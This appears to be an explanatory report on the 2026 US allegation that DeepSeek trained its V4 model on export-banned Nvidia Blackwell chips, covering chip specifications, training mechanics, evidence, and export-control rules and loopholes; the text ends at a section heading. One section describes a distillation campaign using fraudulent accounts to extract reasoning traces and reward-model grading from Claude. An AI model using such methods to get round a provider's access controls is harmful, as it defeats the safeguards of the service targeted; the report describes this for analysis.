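# The US allegation that DeepSeek trained a model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips

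## DeepSeek, Nvidia's Blackwell chips and how models are trained

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official accused DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, of training its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, a generation of AI processors from the US company Nvidia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported the accusation without naming the official, who would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek released the model, V4, two months later.

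The accusation combines several claims that could be true or false independently. DeepSeek may or may not have used Blackwell chips. If it did, the chips may have been in China or another country, and DeepSeek may have bought them, received them from smugglers or rented remote access to them. Whether anyone broke US law depends on these facts.

The United States required an export license for any shipment of Blackwell chips to China. In February 2026 Reuters reported that US export controls barred such shipments.

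### DeepSeek before V4

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. By 2021 he had begun buying Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) in bulk. GPUs do many calculations at once and are the main hardware for AI. Below, "chip" means a GPU built for data centers. Liang reportedly acquired 10,000 A100s, an older type, before Washington restricted sales to China, so DeepSeek started with a large stock of chips.

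DeepSeek makes open-weight large language models, which anyone can download and run. Few people outside the field followed the company until 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before answering. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that R1's ability and efficiency shocked investors, and that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. R1 also troubled the US government because a Chinese start-up had come close to the best American models even though the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022.

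Congress took up the matter within three months. In a bipartisan report, announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), members of the House Select Committee on China called the company a serious national security threat. They accused it of sending American users' data to China and of training on material unlawfully taken from US models. Relaying press reports, they also wrote that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and "may" have got them by evading export controls. In a later letter, the committee wrote that Nvidia's own records showed the chipmaker had helped DeepSeek to improve R1.

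DeepSeek's own figure is much smaller. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips to train DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for the Chinese market. An Nvidia spokesperson called the series "fully compliant" with export rules (TechPowerUp, 2023). Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the number that made headlines.

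The two figures can both be right. DeepSeek's smaller figure covers one official training run and, as the company acknowledged, leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, while the committee's covers everything DeepSeek had used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3's size and training data and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. This outside estimate makes the size of the run believable, but it does not show how many other chips the company had.

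*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for the V3 cluster that could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs. DeepSeek installed just over two thousand, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". So its engineers had said in print, well before the accusation, that they wanted more chips than they could get.

### Training, inference and weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them. Before training, engineers set the weights to pseudorandom values, which is called initialization, and the model produces gibberish. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and compute the model's prediction for each next token. Software then measures how far the predictions are from the real text, calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to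 reduce the error, and applies these changes before the next batch.

DeepSeek put 14.8 trillion tokens through this cycle during pre-training, the main phase of V3's training. Post-training, which shapes how a model answers people, took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours.

Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and it takes far fewer chips than training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek using groups of 32 H800s to process users' prompts to V3 and R1, and groups of 144 to generate the replies. A company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another, so proof that DeepSeek ran a model on Blackwell chips would not show that it had trained the model on them.

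Training takes thousands of chips partly because it requires so much arithmetic. A single H800 would have needed about 318 years to train V3, while 2,048 of them took roughly 57 days.

Memory is the next constraint. An H800 holds 80 gigabytes, and V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so storing them alone requires nine chips. Training needs much more memory, both for a higher-precision master copy of the weights and for the calculations in progress. Engineers therefore have to split the model across many chips.

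The chips also have to exchange data constantly. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, in which most of the weights sit in 256 blocks per layer, called experts. Each token passes through only eight of these, plus one that all tokens share. This saves arithmetic, because only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights are used for each token, but it adds traffic, because a token's eight experts usually sit on different chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, moving data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations themselves. To avoid this delay, the engineers scheduled the two to overlap and dedicated 20 of each chip's streaming multiprocessors, the processing units inside an Nvidia GPU, to handling the traffic. Two thousand unconnected chips spread across many buildings would have been nearly useless for such a run.

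### Hopper and Blackwell

The H800, H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B100, B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose processor, or CPU.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips differ in the number formats they support as well as in speed. A chip can store a number in 16 bits, 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but saves memory and lets the chip process more numbers per second. Hopper chips added hardware support for FP8, and Blackwell chips added it for FP4, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

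Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. The table gives "dense" speeds, which don't assume this, in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). The H200 figures are from Nvidia's specifications. The B200 figures are one eighth of those Nvidia lists for an eight-chip server, and the resulting FP8 speed matches the one in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). The GB200's memory and speeds are from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, and its link speed is half of what Nvidia gives for a two-GPU module. The H800's memory bandwidth and FP8 speed are from Nvidia's H100 datasheet, because the only cuts to the H800 that Zhao and colleagues mention are slower links and slower high-precision arithmetic of a kind that V3's training did not rely on.

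| Chip | Generation | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Link to neighboring chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Hopper | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 TFLOPS | none | 400 GB/s |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1,979 TFLOPS | none | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | Blackwell | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 4,500 TFLOPS | 9,000 TFLOPS | 1,800 GB/s |
| GB200 (per GPU) | Blackwell | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 5,000 TFLOPS | 10,000 TFLOPS | 1,800 GB/s |

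On paper, then, about 900 B200s equal the 2,048 H800s behind V3. (Real clusters never reach their paper speeds, so this is only a guide to scale.)

DeepSeek had a particular reason to find Blackwell attractive, because it had trained V3 in FP8, which was awkward on Hopper chips. Zhao and colleagues describe V3 as the first large open model trained this way. Hopper kept too few digits when adding up long columns of FP8 products, so DeepSeek's engineers had to move partial sums to another part of the chip after every 128 elements. To limit rounding errors, they also scaled numbers in small groups, which Hopper did not support directly. In their paper, they asked chipmakers to build such scaling into the hardware and cited Blackwell as an example. This shows that they had studied the design, but it is not evidence that they had the chips in 2025.

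A published model's 4-bit weights would not by themselves prove much about which chips it was trained on. Engineers were already using software to compress finished models to 4 bits, regardless of the hardware used to train them.

### Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks

Blackwell chips reach data centers in two forms, and the difference matters for smuggling. One is a server with eight GPUs, such as Nvidia's DGX B200, which is 44 centimeters high, 48 wide and 90 deep. It is a complete computer with its own CPUs, storage and network ports, and it draws at most about 14.3 kilowatts. An operator can install one, test it, and connect it to others by network cable. DeepSeek built the V3 cluster the same way, from 256 servers with eight H800s each.

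The other form is the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs connected so closely that software can treat them as a single huge GPU. The rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. Its GPUs communicate through nine trays of switches and 5,000 cables totalling two miles, according to DCD's *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs*.

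The GPUs sit in thin trays. In the version that Supermicro describes in *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025), each tray holds four GPUs, draws power from shelves elsewhere in the rack and depends on liquid cooling, so a tray cannot work on its own, unlike a DGX box. Eight-chip servers can be shipped one at a time, but anyone who wanted to move an NVL72 in secret would have to ship the whole cabinet, or take it apart and rebuild the wiring and plumbing at the other end.

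An NVL72 rack would still be worth some effort for a company with DeepSeek's kind of model. In the V3 cluster, each chip could exchange data quickly with only seven others, and everything else went over a network several times slower. In an NVL72, each chip has fast links to 71 others. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, when running V3, communication alone would cap output at about 67 tokens per second for each user on the slower network and about 1,200 with the links of a GB200 NVL72. They called the second figure purely theoretical and had not tested it. The calculation covers inference, where the gain is easiest to calculate, but training a mixture-of-experts model involves the same exchange of tokens between chips.

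### Timeline

- **1 December 2025:** DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3.2.
- **December 2025:** President Donald Trump decides to let Chinese firms buy the H200.
- **December 2025:** The technology outlet The Information reports that DeepSeek smuggled thousands of chips into China for its next model.
- **February 2026:** The US company Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to train its models on the output of Anthropic's Claude.
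- **23 February 2026:** A senior US official tells Reuters that DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips.
- **24 April 2026:** DeepSeek releases a preview of V4.
- **Summer 2026:** White House adviser Michael Kratsios says that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.
- **31 July 2026:** DeepSeek releases the full version of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model.
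- **13 August 2026:** DeepSeek releases the full version of V4-Pro, the larger one.
- **September 2026:** Bloomberg reports that DeepSeek plans a data center in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei chips.
- **November 2026:** Researchers publish a forensic study of V4's weights.
- **November 2026:** Washington still bars exports to China of Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin, The Straits Times reports.

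## What the US official said in February 2026

The US official told Reuters on 23 February, without qualification, that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were "likely" clustered at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and that the US government believed DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The official also said the model "likely" relied on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others, in this case models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

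A follow-up Reuters story, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, added that DeepSeek planned to say publicly that it had trained the model on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. The story was mainly about early access to the model. According to two unnamed sources, DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' head start to tune their software for it, and did not show it to Nvidia or AMD. That fits a plan to promote Huawei, but it doesn't indicate which chips trained the model, because this kind of tuning is meant to make a finished model run well.

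The first story said the government believed DeepSeek "will" remove the indicators, while the second said DeepSeek "may seek to". The first said the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia, and the second said, with no hedge, that they were in "a cluster in mainland China". Little can be inferred from these differences, because most of the words are the reporters' own. The official's only remark about chips that Reuters quoted directly in the first story was a statement of policy, "we're not shipping Blackwells to China".

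Reuters also did not name the model in its first story, calling it only DeepSeek's latest, due as soon as the following week. The follow-up story identified it as V4, which was still two months from release. The public therefore could not inspect the model when the official made the accusation, and DeepSeek had time to train it further before its release, on whatever chips it had.

The official did not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips, and declined to say whether the news would affect the decision on letting DeepSeek buy H200s. Reuters did not report the number of chips, the dates or the supplier. Without the number, "trained on Blackwell" could describe thousands of chips running for two months or a much smaller job at the end. A company that used Blackwell chips only for post-training, which was a tiny share of the work on V3, would still, in a sense, have trained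 its model on them.

### How much one unnamed official can establish

The claim came from one unnamed US official, so Reuters went too far in describing its story as US government "confirmation" that DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, did not respond to Reuters, and the government published nothing to back the claim.

Two months before the official spoke, The Information had reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips to develop its next model. The official's account agrees with that report and would support it if it came from separate intelligence. But the official may have relied on that report, or the same informant may have spoken to both the government and the press. Since the official would not say how the government knew, readers can't treat the two accounts as independent.

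Still, the testimony has some value. Governments can intercept messages, use satellites and question informants, and a senior official may see the results. The claim about Inner Mongolia is also specific enough to be proved wrong. But an unnamed official faces few personal consequences for a mistake, and outsiders can't ask whether the official had read the intelligence or only heard about it in a meeting.

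The official was not necessarily neutral, either. The administration was then arguing over how many chips to sell to China. The H200 sales that President Trump had approved in December had stalled over the conditions attached. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, thought sales would weaken Huawei's incentive to catch up, while opponents feared the chips would help China's military. An official who wanted to stop the sales could gain from a story about DeepSeek breaking the rules, though one who favored them could use the same story to argue that the ban was not working.

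The timing suggests another possible motive. DeepSeek's R1 had embarrassed Washington a year before, and a new model was apparently days away. If the new model was good, the public would already have heard that DeepSeek had built it with banned American chips and answers copied from American models. In *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, The Decoder interpreted the timing of the leaks as a hint that strong results were coming.

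The suspicion predated the Blackwell claim. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Howard Lutnick, now commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and that "they found their ways around it", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025). He was talking about an earlier model, but his testimony means senior people in the administration were disposed to believe the Blackwell claim before they had any evidence for it. The claim could still be true, since officials often leak true information for selfish reasons.

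Two of the official's other claims make the main allegation hard to disprove. The official said DeepSeek would remove signs of Blackwell chips from its files and would credit Huawei. A lack of such signs, or a credit to Huawei, would therefore be consistent with the allegation. Either would also be expected if DeepSeek had trained the model on Huawei chips, so neither could settle much. Better evidence would have to come from something DeepSeek could not easily alter, or from someone other than DeepSeek.

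| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell chips | Logs from the training run, testimony from engineers who worked on it, or traces of Blackwell arithmetic in the weights | Logs that account for the whole run on other chips |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | Serial numbers, shipping papers or an inspection that place them there | Records of the run at another site, or proof that the Inner Mongolia site could not yet power such a cluster |
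| DeepSeek would remove signs of US chips | Internal instructions to do so, or an earlier copy of the files with the signs still in it | Obvious signs of US chips in the released files |
| DeepSeek would say it had used Huawei chips | A public statement from the company | Silence, or a statement crediting other chips |
| The model relied on distillation from US models | US companies' account logs, matched to DeepSeek's training data | A full record of the training data with no such material in it |

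In November 2026, researchers found some evidence of the kind in the first row. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) described it as Blackwell fingerprints in Chinese models.

### Use, location, access and legality

Press coverage often treated the accusation as a single claim, that DeepSeek had smuggled chips. It really involves four questions:

- Use: did DeepSeek train V4, or part of it, on Blackwell chips? The official's answer was yes.
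- Location: where were the chips while they did the work? The official thought probably Inner Mongolia.
- Access: did DeepSeek buy the chips, rent them, or get them from smugglers? The official would not say.
- Legality: did anyone break US law, and if so, who? Reuters attributed no direct answer to the official. It wrote that the training "could represent" a violation and, in the follow-up, that it "appears to violate" the controls.

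In Senate testimony in June 2026, former National Security Council official David Feith described several ways Chinese companies get advanced chips (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Some obtain smuggled chips, which is illegal. Some apparently bought servers through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, using a gap in the rules. Some rent chips abroad over a network, a practice Feith said Washington had known about for years and never dealt with. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the administration issued rules to restrict renting only in November 2026.

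The legal case therefore depends heavily on where the chips were, and the official hedged on that point. If the Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, somebody had almost certainly broken US law, because the United States was not allowing such shipments to China. The violator may have been an exporter or a middleman, and DeepSeek's own liability would depend on what it did and knew. If the chips were in a rented data center in Malaysia, DeepSeek could have trained all of V4 on them without any violation. The official's confident claim about training would be true in both cases.

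### The distillation allegations

The official's remark about distillation echoed complaints that two American companies had just made. In a memo sent to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US labs and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its defenses, according to a Bloomberg account in Taipei Times (2026). The committee later quoted the memo's claim that DeepSeek had used "obfuscated third-party routers", meaning intermediaries that hide where a request comes from.

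On 23 February, the same day as the Reuters story, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000 of these exchanges, about 1% of the total, while MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce examples for training a model to reason. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that Claude could serve as a reward model, a program that scores a new model's attempts during training. DeepSeek also asked for harmless rewrites of politically sensitive questions,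 which Anthropic thought were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics. Anthropic noticed that the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and it used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific DeepSeek researchers.

This is much more detail than the official gave about chips. Anthropic explained how it knew, though it competes with DeepSeek and did not publish the underlying logs. The exchanges from these accounts could not have replaced DeepSeek's main training run. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text in V3's pre-training. They could still have been useful in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can help a lot.

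Anthropic's logs record requests to its own service, so they don't show which chips DeepSeek used to train its model. DeepSeek could have copied Claude's answers and trained on its old H800s, or trained on smuggled Blackwells without ever sending Claude a prompt.

Anthropic alleged violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, while the chip claim concerns export controls. Distillation is often legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, praised legitimate distillation for its part in open AI development while accusing a Chinese company of covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

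Anthropic argued that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The argument has some merit, since a company needs computing power to train on the answers it collects. But it is a policy argument from a company that has long supported the controls, and it would apply equally to a company with many older chips.

### Kratsios' accusation against Moonshot

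On 22 July 2026, the government made a similar accusation, this time through a named official. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's most capable public model, to develop its new model Kimi K3. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Blackwell-generation GB300s and had used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* carried the Reuters report and the Chinese embassy's denial.

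The unnamed official was sure that DeepSeek had trained its model on Blackwells but less sure where. Kratsios was sure that Moonshot had the servers and had used them in Thailand, though he was less sure that it had trained anything on them. His allegation leaves more doubt about whether the conduct was illegal, because the rules might have permitted Chinese access to Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*.

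Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios, too, presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the two release dates left enough time for this.

Other reports, however, soon supported the chip claim. OODA Loop relayed that three people familiar with the matter had confirmed that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. In November, the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that confidential financial documents showed Moonshot had access to B300s, another Blackwell type, in servers in China worth 2.2 billion baht. Moonshot may have used chips in both countries, so the documents don't contradict Kratsios, but they suggest that he had described only part of its supply.

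A comparable Chinese company apparently obtained Blackwell chips, some of them inside China. This makes the DeepSeek claim somewhat more believable, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek itself.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed that week a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were getting advanced US chips. The February accusation against DeepSeek had produced no announcement of this kind.

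### Official statements on DeepSeek after February

As of early December 2026, no named administration official appears to have repeated or withdrawn the claim that DeepSeek trained on Blackwell chips, or to have published evidence for it.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had received OpenAI's memo, repeated the claim in an April 2026 report, writing that a senior official had "confirmed" the chip use. Its sources were the Reuters story, the earlier report in The Information and a Bloomberg article about DeepSeek hiring engineers for a data center in Inner Mongolia. The committee put quotation marks around Reuters' paraphrase about the location, as if those had been the official's exact words. It added no new evidence that Blackwell chips were at the data center. In its chapter on distillation, the committee also urged BIS to consider DeepSeek for the Entity List, the government's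 list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US technology, but it recommended different measures in its chapter on smuggled chips.

At a Senate hearing that same month, Senator Jeanne Shaheen told Lutnick that she had intelligence that top-quality American chips were going to China. According to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*, he told the senators that the United States was not selling Blackwells to China and that Chinese state-affiliated companies were not buying them. "They have not bought any as of today," he told Shaheen. His statement does not contradict the February claim, because he was talking about licensed sales, which exclude smuggled chips.

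Kratsios made the distillation complaint on the record on 23 April, the day before DeepSeek released its V4 preview. In a memo, he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, as AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reported. Within two months, a named official had thus backed the February official's least certain claim about technology, at least in general terms, but none had backed the chip claim.

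In June, the press reported that the US government had been about to put DeepSeek on the Entity List but had held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) reports that the grounds were support for China's military and intelligence services. If the government had solid proof of a cluster of banned chips, one might expect the grounds to include it, though officials may have wanted to protect their sources or thought the military case was enough.

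When Reuters covered Kratsios' post about Moonshot in July, it mentioned the DeepSeek accusation in one sentence, again attributing it to a senior official who spoke in February.

This silence is poor evidence that the claim was weak, given how the government has handled other smuggling cases. In December 2026, insiders told CBS News that Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. One source said in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. If the insiders are right, a frustrated official would have a reason to talk to a reporter, and the lack of a public case against DeepSeek could reflect either a lack of evidence or a lack of will to pursue it.

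## What US export rules barred and which routes they left open

In February 2026, US law restricted where sellers could send Blackwell chips and who could receive them, but it did not forbid a Chinese company to train a model on them. A DeepSeek training run on Blackwell chips could therefore be legal or involve a crime, depending on how the company got access to them.

BIS enforces these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or a new use within a foreign country, so a chip stays subject to US rules after its first sale abroad. They also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

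### How BIS scores a chip

BIS classifies advanced chips under the number 3A090, and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the full entry. A chip falls into the top tier, 3A090.a, if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this tier if its TPP per square millimeter of silicon is at least 5.92.

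The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the arithmetic in training or running a neural network. The industry counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for this. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

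BIS counts dense speeds, and if a chip supports several number formats, its highest score counts.

At the B200's dense FP4 speed of 9,000 TFLOPS, from Nvidia's specifications, the score is:

9,000 × 4 = 36,000

The B200's figure of 36,000 is 7.5 times the threshold. An exporter could not lower it by choosing another number format. Glenn Lockwood's technical notes on the B200 list 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 2,250 at 16 bits, and multiplying each speed by its bit length also gives 36,000.

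Older chips exceed the threshold too. The A100, which Liang bought in bulk before the restrictions, scores 4,992, and the H200 and H800 each score about 15,800. Nvidia could initially sell the H800 in China because the 2022 control applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, and Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to stay below that limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with a simpler one based on processing performance, which brought the H800 under the control.

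### Licenses and the presumption of denial

The license requirement for sending Blackwell chips to China was close to a ban, because BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse a license unless the applicant gave a strong reason to grant one.

BIS relaxed its presumption of denial for some weaker chips five weeks before the accusation against DeepSeek. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force from 15 January, it began to judge applications for China case by case if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, so its sale could be approved case by case. The B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, so the presumption of denial still applied to it.

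In August 2025, President Trump said he might allow Nvidia to sell China a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. By November he had reversed himself, saying that the United States should keep the most advanced chips for itself.

A B200 with half its speed would score 18,000, nearly four times the licensing threshold but below the 21,000 limit that BIS adopted in January. A version made only for China still would not have qualified under the January rule, which covered only chips that were already on sale in the United States. The rule also capped exports of each product to China at half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, so the cap for such a chip would have been zero.

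### Direct shipment and diversion

Shipping Blackwell chips directly to a data center in Inner Mongolia without a license would have broken the rules, whether the shipment left from the United States or from a factory in Taiwan. BIS applies the same license requirement to servers and other equipment that contain the chips.

Diversion is harder to detect because the first sale can be legal. In February 2026, an exporter could in practice sell Blackwell servers to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent without a BIS license. On paper, such sales required a license worldwide under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to ration advanced chips among countries. But BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. That left the older requirements, which covered China and a few dozen other countries.

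If the Malaysian buyer then sent the servers to China, that reexport needed a license, which BIS would almost certainly have refused. The buyer would have broken the law, and so would any middleman who knowingly helped. The original exporter's liability would depend on what it knew at the time of the sale. An exporter cannot protect itself by choosing not to find out, because BIS forbids companies to "self-blind" and publishes lists of warning signs they should check.

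This is the route that fits the smuggling reports of December 2025. It is also the one that may leave no sign of a violation in a seller's own records, which would list a permitted buyer in a permitted country.

### Overseas subsidiaries and the guidance of May 2026

A Chinese company could also buy chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore and keep them there. BIS had tried to close this route on 17 November 2023 by requiring a license for sales to any company, wherever located, that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was. The same requirement covered Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).

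A change in drafting then put the license requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies in doubt. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, from its own section into the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the new parts of the worldwide requirement. The subsidiary requirement predated the rule, but it was now in a provision that BIS had largely set aside. A seller who read the announcement too quickly or too optimistically could conclude that a Singapore company with a Chinese parent no longer needed a license.

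Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that officials feared Chinese companies had used this gap to buy Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries abroad. She gave Alibaba as an example of a company that could have done so.

BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the agency wrote that exporters had asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, and answered: "The answer is yes." The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that the guidance closed an ambiguity created by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule. On 17 June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License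 Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers whole servers as well as loose chips.

BIS seems to have the better argument. Its May 2025 announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and the license requirement for these sales was older. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS also said that it "maintains" a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, which implies that those sales already needed a license. Anyone who sold Blackwells to such a company after 15 January 2026 had that published warning, so they have a weaker excuse than someone who sold in the second half of 2025.

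The timing of the guidance also suggests that BIS was clarifying existing rules. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance came just after the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had not properly notified Congress of its decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. That failure did not affect the older license requirements.

The BIS guidance did not, "until further notice", require "bona fide operators" of foreign data centers to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had, as long as their other activities complied with the regulations. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* applies this even to data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Baker McKenzie reads it as a limited exception to the ban on handling illegally exported goods, but warns that BIS never defined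 "bona fide operator". It advises operators to reassess their obligations whenever they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services.

DeepSeek could have gained little from this leniency if the chips were in Inner Mongolia. Even if one of its subsidiaries had lawfully bought servers in another country, taking them into China would have required a reexport license.

### Renting chips abroad

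A company that rents computing power sends its data and code to someone else's machines and gets back the results, such as trained weights, while the chips stay where they are. For this reason, BIS decided in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, a data center in Malaysia could generally rent Blackwells to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

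BIS had made one exception that could matter for DeepSeek. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) warned that supplying chips to train a model for a Chinese company could require a license if the supplier knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning applied to sellers who knew that a cloud provider would use the chips for such training, and to providers who started using chips they already owned for it. It also applied to Americans who supported the training in other ways, such as under a service contract.

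Renting chips to DeepSeek could also have been illegal if the company was helping China's military and intelligence services, which is the reported reason for the plan to put it on the Entity List. But US officials would have to show that the supplier knew what the model was for. Knowing only that the customer was Chinese would not be enough. A general-purpose chatbot that anyone can download is a difficult case, because the Chinese military can use it whatever its developer intended.

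Renting chips can also closely resemble buying them. A Chinese company might rent a few chips for an afternoon from a provider with thousands of customers. It might also contract for a whole cluster before the provider has ordered the hardware, use every chip in it for years and pay enough to cover the purchase price. The provider would still own the chips, but the regulations require a license when chips are "for" a company headquartered in China, and BIS could argue that these were.

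### Who could be liable

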